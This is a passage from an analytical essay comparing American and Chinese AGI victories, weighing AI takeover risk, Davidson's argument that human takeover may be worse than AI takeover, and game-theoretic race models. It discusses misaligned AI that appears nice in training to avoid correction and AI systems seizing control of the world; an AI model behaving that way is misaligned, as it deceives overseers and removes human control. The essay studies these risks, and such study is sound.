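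In a rich enough world, though, 6 per cent might be plenty. If AGI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 6 per cent of it would be six times today's world output. Whether the rich shared would matter a great deal during the transition, when many people could lose their incomes. But in the far future even stingy rulers could keep everyone comfortable by giving up a small share of their wealth, so sharing wealth is a weaker reason for a long-term thinker to prefer China than it first appears.

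### What America might do with its power

If Kissinger was right that Americans feel obliged to spread their values, people in other countries have some reason to find American power more dangerous than Chinese power. A government that thinks its system is right for all of humanity has a reason to impose it on other countries, but it may leave them alone if it thinks the system suits only its own people.

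But universal values also give a government a reason to care about foreigners. One commenter found that people he spoke to in China were puzzled that a country might do anything other than put itself first, whereas "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals. If America dominated the world, its belief in universal values could lead it to protect people everywhere or to tolerate no alternatives to those values.

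*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* strongly favours liberal democracy but acknowledges that the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. A commenter on its Effective Altruism Forum version adds the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, in which between 500,000 and a million people died. Western powers encouraged the killers and gave them intelligence. The commenter argues that people who feel sure their worldview is rational and benevolent can be dangerous without being fanatics.

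Democracies still have a much better record on mass killing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30 per cent to authoritarian ones and less than 3 per cent to democracies. Blaming democracies for every death in Indonesia would add less than half a percentage point to their share. Many of these classifications are uncertain, and the comparison favours democracies because there were few of them for much of the period. But the gap is so large that it probably reflects a real difference between systems.

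That is a reason to prefer an American win only if America stays a democracy. A few American companies own the most advanced AI, so the risk of a small group using AI to seize power may be especially high in the United States. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that US presidents, like CCP leaders, reach the top partly because they seek power, and that either might use AGI to keep it.

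Suppose, in the example where a great future is worth 100 and a pleasant one 5, that a small American group in control would have the same 4 per cent chance of reaching the great future as the CCP. If half of American wins put such a group in control, the average value of an American win would fall from 14.5 to 11.65. Lasting Chinese control would then be worth 0.76 times as much as an American win, instead of 0.61.

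Western pluralism might also disappear without a coup. Copies of a single AI might run companies more efficiently than people who disagree with one another, and competition could push everyone to use them. Alternatively, small groups might leave for colonies with vast computing power and their own rules, some of them horrible.

One commenter doubts that we can predict much from today's politics. Neither the *Communist Manifesto* nor the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that defended the American constitution, discusses beings with godlike power. Accidents of culture and the psychology of a few individuals might matter more than a country's political system, and those individuals could vary a lot within each country. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a leading model for anyone to use, while several American rivals kept theirs closed.

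### How an American win looks from elsewhere

Chinese officials describe American dominance as hegemony and say Washington uses sanctions, military interventions and control of important technologies to keep other countries subordinate. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

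Officials have an obvious interest in making this argument, but the fear behind it is reasonable. Anthropic says the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic believes this would protect democracy, but someone in Beijing could see it as a plan to keep a sixth of humanity permanently behind.

Some Chinese thinkers want a different kind of world order. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang has revived the ancient idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", to argue for a system that treats no country as an outsider. Critics suspect that China would be at the top of such a system.

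The CCP also has its own account of why its rule is legitimate. According to one participant in the LessWrong discussion, Americans prevent dictatorship by giving each individual a vote, while the Chinese system claims to represent the people as a whole through the party. In this view, if a leader became an unpopular dictator, the masses would force the party to change direction. An older Chinese tradition held that an oppressive ruler lost the "mandate of heaven", which made it right to revolt. Obedient AI soldiers would weaken this safeguard because it depends on the people being able to frighten their rulers. They would weaken elections too, but a president would first have to cancel, rig or ignore one.

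Western debates rarely go into this much detail. A contributor to *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* thinks that even textbook summaries of China's political mission and beliefs would help people who work on AI safety. The contributor regards the Chinese government as inhumane and does not argue that understanding it would make everyone like it.

It is also hard to know what Chinese people think. In *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, one person suggests that China might be a better guardian of global safety than the United States. Another asks in reply whether anyone could argue the opposite on a Chinese forum without fear of punishment. This is a fair point about which society would notice its mistakes sooner, though it doesn't prove the suggestion wrong.

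For people who live in neither country, a central question is how the winner would treat foreigners. One commenter argues that almost every nation has emigrants in America who care about the people back home, and notes that the heads of Google and Microsoft were born in India. He fears that a CCP superintelligence might care only about Han Chinese people, and might even kill everyone else. That fear goes far beyond what the party's treatment of minorities at home suggests, and China's foreign policy gives little support for it.

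Another participant, who is not American, accepts that Americans would be better off if America won but sees no clear evidence that Donald Trump cares more about the rest of the world than the CCP does. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* raises the possibility that AI could automate sanctions. The US government has imposed financial sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert who has accused Israel of genocide. With AI, it could do the same to anyone in the world whose activism it disliked. People outside both countries, in Kenya or Brazil for example, might reasonably find that more frightening than censorship within China.

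### From these arguments to v

The table converts several of these positions into values of v. As before, a Chinese win has a 20 per cent chance of bringing lasting control, every other outcome is worth 1, and the takeover risks are 31 per cent after an American win and 37.4 per cent after a Chinese one.

| What someone believes | Value of lasting Chinese control | v | Future quality's share of D |
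|---|---|---|---|
| A pleasant life is most of what matters, and the CCP would provide it equally well | 0.985 | 0.997 | 3% |
| A pleasant life is most of what matters, but life under the CCP would be a fifth less pleasant | 0.80 | 0.96 | 30% |
| The best futures are far better than pleasant ones, but half of American wins end in rule by a small group | 0.76 | 0.95 | 34% |
| The best futures are far better, and America stays pluralistic | 0.61 | 0.92 | 46% |
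| The same, with one extra percentage point of risk of mass torture under the CCP | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

Delaney would probably choose something near the bottom of the table, or lower still. People who prefer a Chinese-led future would put v above 1, which the table doesn't cover. Takeover risk is the larger stake in the first four rows, though only barely in the fourth. In the last row, a difference of one percentage point in the risk of mass torture is enough to reverse that. No survey or historical record could detect a difference that small, or show which country's victory would make mass torture more likely.

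## Judging how bad a future run by AI would be

People who debate AI takeover usually treat a future run by misaligned AI as worth nothing, often without saying so. This amounts to setting a to 0 in the formula. Any higher value would shrink the takeover stake.

Some people think AI rule might be better than rule by a human dictator. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares an AI takeover with one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize the world. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls the essay a rough research note.

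### How people and AI systems learn to behave

Davidson first compares how humans and AI systems are rewarded. Evolution often favoured people who were selfish or cruel when they could get away with it. People still gain from subtler kinds of selfishness, because nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers can monitor an AI system much more closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson thinks today's models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people, and he expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

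The January 2025 version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, claimed that developers only ever reward AI systems for being nice and helpful. By May, Davidson had changed "being" to "appearing". The change matters because a misaligned system could behave well in training just to avoid correction.

One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares Claude to an alien that has landed on Earth and realised that people will kill it if it isn't nice. Another replies that if someone plays a kind role in every relevant situation, the role has become who they are. But the relevant situation here is controlling the world, and no AI has ever been in it, so nobody knows whether the kindness would last.

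Experiments with games don't settle this. A commenter cites one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game that rewards betrayal, compared with 37 per cent for people. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over many generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying one another. These models are now old and had nothing to gain or lose.

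### Which people and which systems would seize power

An average person wouldn't take over the world, and perhaps an average AI system wouldn't either. The fair comparison is therefore between the people who would seize power and the AI systems that would.

Davidson thinks this selection makes AI look worse, because people know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what humans value. Suppose, using invented scores, that the goodness of human values follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that of AI values follows one with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about 26 and the AI systems about 14. AI systems score higher overall, but those that seize power score lower than the humans who do, because AI scores vary more.

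He then partly withdraws this argument. Whether an AI system seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it accepts human control and respects rules. Training might give a system decent goals but fail to make it accept correction. Suppose half of the AI systems that took over were like this and had average values, while the other half scored below 30 as before. The average score for all of these systems would then be about 37, better than the humans' 26.

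Selection also favors bad human rulers. Davidson expects the kind of person who seizes the world to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Such people are often cruel because cruelty helps them get ahead, so they might behave better once they had everything they wanted. Others enjoy cruelty or want revenge, and absolute power would make it easier for them to act on these desires.

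Even a small chance of a sadistic ruler could make a future under someone who has seized power worse than one run by AI. Suppose such a future is usually worth 0.4, but has a 5 per cent chance of involving mass torture and being worth −10. Its expected value is then −0.12, which is worse than an AI-run future worth 0. AI systems probably wouldn't torture people out of spite, but they could cause enormous suffering through indifference, for example by creating vast numbers of digital workers that feel pain. The value of an AI-run future, a, could therefore be negative too.

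Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. A human ruler might respond badly to threats, make disastrous commitments or allow a technology that destroys civilisation. An AI system able to seize the world would have to be extremely capable, so it should avoid such mistakes. This seems less important than he suggests, because a person who took over with the help of superintelligent AI could ask it for advice, as he acknowledges, and competence also makes bad goals more dangerous.

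### Training on automated tasks

Davidson's best argument against his own view is that future systems may learn their values differently. Developers are running out of internet text, so more training may consist of games, software engineering and AI research that a computer scores automatically. Such training rewards a system for making progress every minute, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. A system with those drives might fill the universe with efficient activity that nobody would find valuable.

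He still expects such a system to care somewhat about being helpful and honest, because developers would also train it to be. They could strengthen these values by having a software-writing AI work in a simulated company and sometimes checking how it treated its colleagues and customers.

The LessWrong commenter evhub thinks Davidson is right only if alignment is easy, and expects heavy training on outcomes to make alignment harder. Another commenter points out that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended, as when a model meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Davidson thinks AI systems would at least care about things humans can understand, but a universe full of rulers would meet that standard and still be worthless.

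AI takeover is also more likely if alignment is hard, which lowers a because the resulting future would then be worse. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, AI takes over 10 per cent of the time and the resulting future is worth 0.7. If it is hard, AI takes over 60 per cent of the time and the resulting future is worth 0.05. Six in seven takeovers then happen when alignment is hard, so a is about 0.14, compared with nearly 0.38 for the simple average of 0.7 and 0.05.

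### Why many people still prefer human rule

The older view is that almost any future run by humans would be better than one run by misaligned AI. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI last, with an exception for rulers who deliberately inflict suffering. One participant in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The participant thinks Davidson's own arguments support the same conclusion, with significant uncertainty.

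A human dictator may have a reason to keep other people alive, because he may want their love, admiration or terrified obedience. Misaligned AI might have no use for anyone. A sceptic replies that a dictator could replace his subjects with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. The sceptic adds that Hitler needed many people's cooperation, and might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he disliked.

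Human rule might also be easier to recover from than AI rule, since a dictator can die or change his mind. But he would probably ask his AI how to make his power permanent.

Another commenter argues that even a terrible ruler would probably care little about other galaxies, so most of the universe could be pretty good even if the places he could see were awful. But many people have strong and ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allowed might send probes to collect all the matter they could reach. His indifference would also protect people in other galaxies only if he had let them settle there.

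### Extinction and survival without power

An AI takeover might not kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks large fractions of humanity would die but extinction is unlikely. He also thinks moderate disagreements about this shouldn't much change what people do. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent.

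The number of survivors matters a great deal to anyone who cares mainly about people alive now. If half of the people alive now died and the rest led powerless lives worth half as much as they would otherwise have been, *a* would be 0.25. But survivors confined to Earth would have only a tiny share of the available resources, and the AI would control the rest. For a longtermist who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, *a* therefore depends almost entirely on what the AI does with its share.

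Human extinction would not necessarily make the future worthless. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation at all, but misaligned AI would probably build one of its own. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues, from a perspective sympathetic to utilitarianism, that this civilisation could be about as valuable as ours. A total utilitarian wants as much wellbeing as possible, whoever experiences it. Satisfying a desire for paperclips could feel good to an AI, just as satisfying a desire for a luxury watch could feel good to a person, even though both desires may look silly.

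This argument holds only if the AI systems are conscious, or if satisfying their preferences matters even when they aren't. The writer thinks consciousness may arise naturally in complex minds, because octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious even though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. The writer also doubts that humans would do much better than AI by utilitarian standards, since most people spend their money on themselves and their families, and breed other conscious beings mostly for food.

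The second argument lowers the value of a human-led future as much as it raises a. But the case for AI still relies on uncertain claims about consciousness and about which experiences are good. It also means little to someone who objects to AI taking over because people never agreed to it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered the question in a 2018 post that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed. He warned against thinking of AI systems as humanity's children, who will go off and make strange art, when it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He also warned that developers could build an AI very good at seeming to deserve sympathy.

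Christiano still thought that some misaligned systems might make good successors to humanity. By his standard, a system qualified only if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, the system's future would have to be worth more than 0.9. When he had to guess, he thought that what misaligned AI did might make up for about a quarter of the value humanity lost, but that more thought could move this estimate to zero or above 90 per cent.

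He preferred aligned AI anyway, because humans who keep control can think longer and hand over power later if they decide to. This gives even someone optimistic about AI's values a good reason to avoid a takeover, though a weaker one if the humans in control would lock in their own views immediately.

### What a higher value does to the comparison

The table uses the same numbers as the first example. The risk of takeover is 30 per cent after an American win and 40 per cent after a Chinese one, and a Chinese-led future is worth 0.8.

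| Value of an AI-run future (a) | Future-quality stake | Takeover stake | Future quality's share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 48% |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0 | 100% |

Raising a from 0 to 0.5 cuts the takeover stake by more than half, from 0.09 to 0.04. A smaller increase can change which stake is larger. With the later estimates (31 and 37.4 per cent for takeover risk, and 0.92 for a Chinese-led future), the takeover stake is larger when a is 0, but the future-quality stake is larger once a rises above about 0.14.

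Only takeovers that depend on who wins the race matter to the comparison. One LessWrong commenter suggests comparing a future in which developers barely fail at alignment with one in which they barely succeed, since a system that is almost aligned is more likely to keep some human values. Suppose that every takeover after an American win would also have happened after a Chinese one, and that those futures are worth 0.1. A Chinese win adds 10 percentage points of takeover risk, all from cases in which alignment barely fails, and those futures are worth 0.5. An American win is then worth 0.73 and a Chinese win 0.56. The difference is 0.17, the same as if every AI-run future were worth 0.5.

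Someone can therefore expect most AI takeovers to be terrible and still use a fairly high *a* when comparing the two countries. Near misses in alignment aren't certain to be better, though, because a system that cares about humans but misunderstands what is good for them might be worse than one that ignores them.

### When AI rule looks better than a Chinese win

If a is greater than v, a takeover after a Chinese win would make the future better. With v at 0.8 and a at 0.85, lowering China's takeover risk from 40 to 30 per cent would reduce the value of a Chinese win by 0.005. Someone with these beliefs would have a reason to oppose helping Chinese developers with safety, even though the same reduction after an American win would add 0.015. The takeover stake would still slightly favour America, and would favour China only if a rose above 0.9.

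Fearing the CCP more than misaligned AI isn't enough to justify this conclusion. In the earlier example, lasting Chinese control is worth 0.6, but v is 0.92 because a Chinese win has only a 20 per cent chance of leading to it. If an AI-run future is worth 0.7, an AI takeover after a Chinese win would still lower the future's value by 0.22 on average, because it would mostly replace futures in which China never dominated the world.

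Davidson's argument doesn't show that a is greater than v either, because he compares AI with people who have seized the world, and a government that builds AGI first need not have done that. Its leaders may be ambitious, and China's never won a free election, but neither country selected its leaders for their willingness to overthrow everyone else. They also share power with other officials, who may disagree with them. A president or party leader who later used AI to rule without those officials would be much more like the people Davidson describes.

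The kind of person likely to control powerful AI depends partly on how they get control of it. One LessWrong commenter worries about people who steal a model from a careless company, since they would have to be able and willing to break into a large corporation or the US government. The commenter thinks the typical result of such a theft would be worse than a typical AI takeover, but that good security would leave AI in the hands of better people.

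The voter who rated an accountable American government at 1.2 and a small American group at 0.4 could agree with Davidson and set *a* at 0.5. She would then rather have AI in charge than the small group. But an average American win without AI takeover is worth 1 to her and an average Chinese one is worth 0.8, so she would still want to prevent an AI takeover whichever country won.

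## How fear of the rival's victory raises the risk for both

The formula treats takeover risk and the value of a Chinese-led future as separate inputs, but in a real race they are connected. A government that thinks its rival's victory would be a catastrophe has a strong reason to skip safety work in order to win. If both governments think this way, each becomes more likely to lose control of its AI, so takeover risk rises whichever one wins.

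### Why two teams might cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple mathematical model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

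A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. When e, which stands for enmity, is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, two teams compete, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

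Suppose both teams have chosen the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, because the winner succeeds with probability s and the team values its own success e more than its rival's. Its gain is therefore ε × se/μ. But in the half of cases where it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. Both teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

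se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

Safety can't go above 1, so both teams take every precaution if enmity (e) is no more than half of μ. When μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent at an enmity of 1, 37.5 per cent at 0.8, and zero at 0.5 or less.

Both teams would do better if both took every precaution. At an enmity of 0.8, this would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.375 to 0.6. But a team that took every precaution alone would usually lose to its less careful rival, and its expected payoff would be only about 0.30.

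### Where enmity comes from

For an American who thinks a future run by misaligned AI is worth nothing, e is 1 − v. Chinese leaders' own e depends on how they would rate an American-led future on a scale where a Chinese-led one is worth 1.

Enmity therefore depends on how much the winner would control, the same disputed question that the future-quality stake depends on. Someone who gives a Chinese win a 20 per cent chance of leading to lasting control, and rates a future under that control at 0.6, has an e of 0.08. In the simplest case of the model, two teams with that level of enmity would not cut corners. Someone who is certain that a Chinese win would lead to lasting control, and rates that future at 0.1, has an e of 0.9. Two teams with that level of enmity would run a 44 per cent risk of disaster.

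In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the belief behind the higher figure the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the first country to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they assume that country could control the system. People who doubt either point have less reason to race. Coming second is tolerable if AI will change the economy without letting one power defeat the rest. If nobody can control superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first.

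The enmity (e) that matters in a race is that of the people making the decisions. A president or party leader who expected to lose his power or his life if the rival won could have a much higher e than most of his citizens. He might also be wrong about what the rival would do.

D, the difference in value between an American and a Chinese win, leaves out the disasters that enmity causes in the model, because it counts only risks that depend on who wins. Both teams take the same risk, so the takeover stake is zero and the future-quality stake is s × e. If enmity (e) rises from 0.5 to 1, the rival's win becomes twice as bad, but the chance that humans keep control (s) halves, so the future-quality stake stays at 0.5. The value of the race to each team still falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and the extra disasters account for at least half of that fall. Someone could correctly conclude that an American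 win matters only for the quality of the future, and miss that this belief had created a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

### What the rivals know about each other

The result that moderate enmity does no harm depends on the teams knowing nothing about anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams, with μ = 1.

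| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is always safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a particular reason to cut corners. In 2013 they thought such ignorance was fairly realistic, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is still partly true, but companies now release models every few months and anyone can test them, so the two countries have a reasonable idea of who is ahead.

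When everyone knows both capabilities, the leader always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a gap of 0.5 or more lets the leader take every precaution. Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. This supports the safety case for a bigger American lead, but the effort to widen the lead could cancel the benefit if it made the rivalry more bitter.

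### How far to trust these percentages

The percentages depend heavily on μ, which nobody has measured. If μ is 2 instead of 1, even total enmity causes no disasters in the simplest case. If it is 0.5, total enmity gives a 75 per cent risk. The finding that greater enmity never makes disaster less likely is more believable than any of the figures, because it holds in every version of the model.

The number of teams also affects the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, two teams that know nothing about capability run no risk, but five such teams run a 60 per cent risk. If the real racers are companies and not countries, two teams are too few to represent them. However, every team in the model has the same enmity towards every other, and an American company probably minds losing to another American company less than its government would mind losing to China.

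Suppose instead that the two countries differ in enmity, with one at 0.2 and the other at 1, and that neither side knows any capability, as before. In the solution to the same game, the calmer country takes every precaution and the hostile one chooses a safety level of about 0.82. The hostile country wins two times in three, and the overall risk of disaster is about 12 per cent, far below the 50 per cent when both are fully hostile. One country can therefore make the race much safer by fearing its rival less, but this is hard to ask of either government because it also makes that country less likely to win.

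The teams in the model understand the risks perfectly. Real developers may cut corners because they think a disaster is unlikely, whatever they think of their rivals, and making them less hostile wouldn't fix that. The race in the model also ends as soon as one team wins, but in reality the other might carry on and lose control of its own system a few months later.

### The country that is behind

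A country that is losing has a different reason to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles by deploying the technology anyway. In that case, catching up lowers the risk to both states, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

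Some invented figures show why. Suppose that recklessness always carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster and that e is 0.5. A laggard that is fairly close has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it is careful and 40 per cent if it is reckless. Being careful is worth 0.55 to it and being reckless 0.60, so it chooses to be reckless. If it is much further behind, its chances might be 5 per cent if careful and 15 per cent if reckless, which makes being careful the better choice, at 0.525 against 0.475. If it has caught up, its chances might be 50 and 60 per cent, and being careful is again better, at 0.75 against 0.70.

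This complicates the earlier assumption that a narrow lead is always more dangerous than a long one. Lengthening the lead could make an equal rival desperate, or make a desperate rival give up. Nobody knows which of these would describe China if it were six or 12 months behind.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. Suppose a powerful system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and neither country dares to use it. If researchers cut the risk to 15 per cent, both might start using it, and the world would be in more danger. This is less likely between bitter enemies, who may already be using their most dangerous systems.

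There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. This chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

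The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they weren't. When the researchers examined the data afterwards, they found that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and that players who were ahead tended to be more careful than those who were behind.

The evidence that players copied each other is stronger than the evidence on the effect of falling behind, which was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Reckless players in this game also endangered only themselves, whereas a disaster in a race to superintelligence would hit both sides. That shared danger might make people more careful, or it might make them feel they had nothing to lose by being reckless too.

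### When stopping is in a country's own interest

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues explain in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma. In their view, racing makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely, so each country would rather hold back as long as it believed the other would too. They disagree with the way people often describe the race, as a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

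An argument for racing and an argument against it both start from the premise that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. If so, a country has a strong reason to build it first, and its rival has an equally strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring only a modest advantage has less reason to fear a war over it, but also less reason to race.

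Roussel and colleagues built a model to calculate which of these two dilemmas applies. In it, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. A country gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C if anyone loses control of superintelligence. W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C has no upper limit. The chance of losing control is 15 per cent for a country that wins by racing, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers, and zero for a country that pauses.

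If the rival is pausing, a country does best to pause as well when

C ≥ W × (1 − P) × (1 − exp(−B)) / 0.15 − 1

P is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing helps. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race, W is 1 and P is 0.5. With B at 1.5, as in the paper's main example, the threshold is about 1.6. Racing against a paused rival would raise a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, but when C is 1.6, the risk of losing control cancels out the benefit.

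If the rival is racing, pausing alone makes sense only when C is above about 8.9. The table shows the three possible situations and converts C to enmity (e) on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, using e = W/(1 + C).

| Cost of losing control (C) | Equivalent enmity | What two equal countries do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Above 0.39 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.10 to 0.39 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
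| Above 8.9 | Below 0.10 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma can each describe the race accurately, depending on how much the countries fear each other. An American who puts v at 0.92 has an enmity of 0.08, and in this model she should want America to pause even if China kept racing. If she put v at 0.8, she should want America to pause only if China paused too. At 0.5, she should want America to race whatever China does.

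That conclusion assumes an idealised pause. In the model, a country that pauses still eventually gets superintelligence, at no risk, and has an 18 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that races. A real pause might not make the technology completely safe, however long it lasted. The model also assumes no cheating, so each country knows whether the other has paused. The risk from racing might be higher or lower than 15 per cent.

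A large lead can make a joint pause harder to keep. Suppose C is 2, which would be enough for two equal countries to pause together, but one country has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway. But the laggard should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The overall risk of losing control is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. As in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger comes from the country that is behind.

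Roussel and colleagues think a joint pause is becoming more realistic because people are taking loss of control more seriously. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. But a voter's C doesn't decide whether a country races, and a government can open a safety institute while racing. Two of the paper's seven contributors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Their affiliation is a reason to look elsewhere for evidence that leaders are changing their minds, though not a reason to reject the mathematics, which anyone can check.

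### War, defeat and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. Their argument about losing control is much like the models', but they add that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who believed the slogan would have an enmity of 1 or more.

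A war could start in several ways. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time in a crisis. Both sides might believe they would win, because AI is harder to count than missiles. Or one side might attack to stop the other from getting a decisive strategic advantage.

Rendall and colleagues aren't sure anyone would launch such an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Such a war would spoil the future whichever country won the race, so most of its harm is missing from D as well.

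Rendall and colleagues also respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that America should race hard so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety and negotiate with China from a position of strength. They reply that China might attack before America reached that point, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in America. They add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern about misalignment.

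The last objection seems the strongest, because it doesn't require a war or a coup. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the race's winner is willing to slow down at the end. Years of telling voters that second place would be a catastrophe would make slowing down harder.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

These models all assume two racers, but it isn't clear that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the race for nuclear weapons, and they don't think Beijing's public words or actions suggest it wants to beat America to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology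 companies, which gain from policies that treat China as a threat.

China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H200 chips and its much lower spending on AI both fit this view.

There is also evidence on the other side. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, among the firms aiming for superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to an American think tank article that Roussel and colleagues cite. In October 2025, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

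A company's ambitions aren't a government's, though. OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence well before anyone could say the American government was. The Chinese government could take over Alibaba's project if it wanted to, just as the American government could take over OpenAI's.

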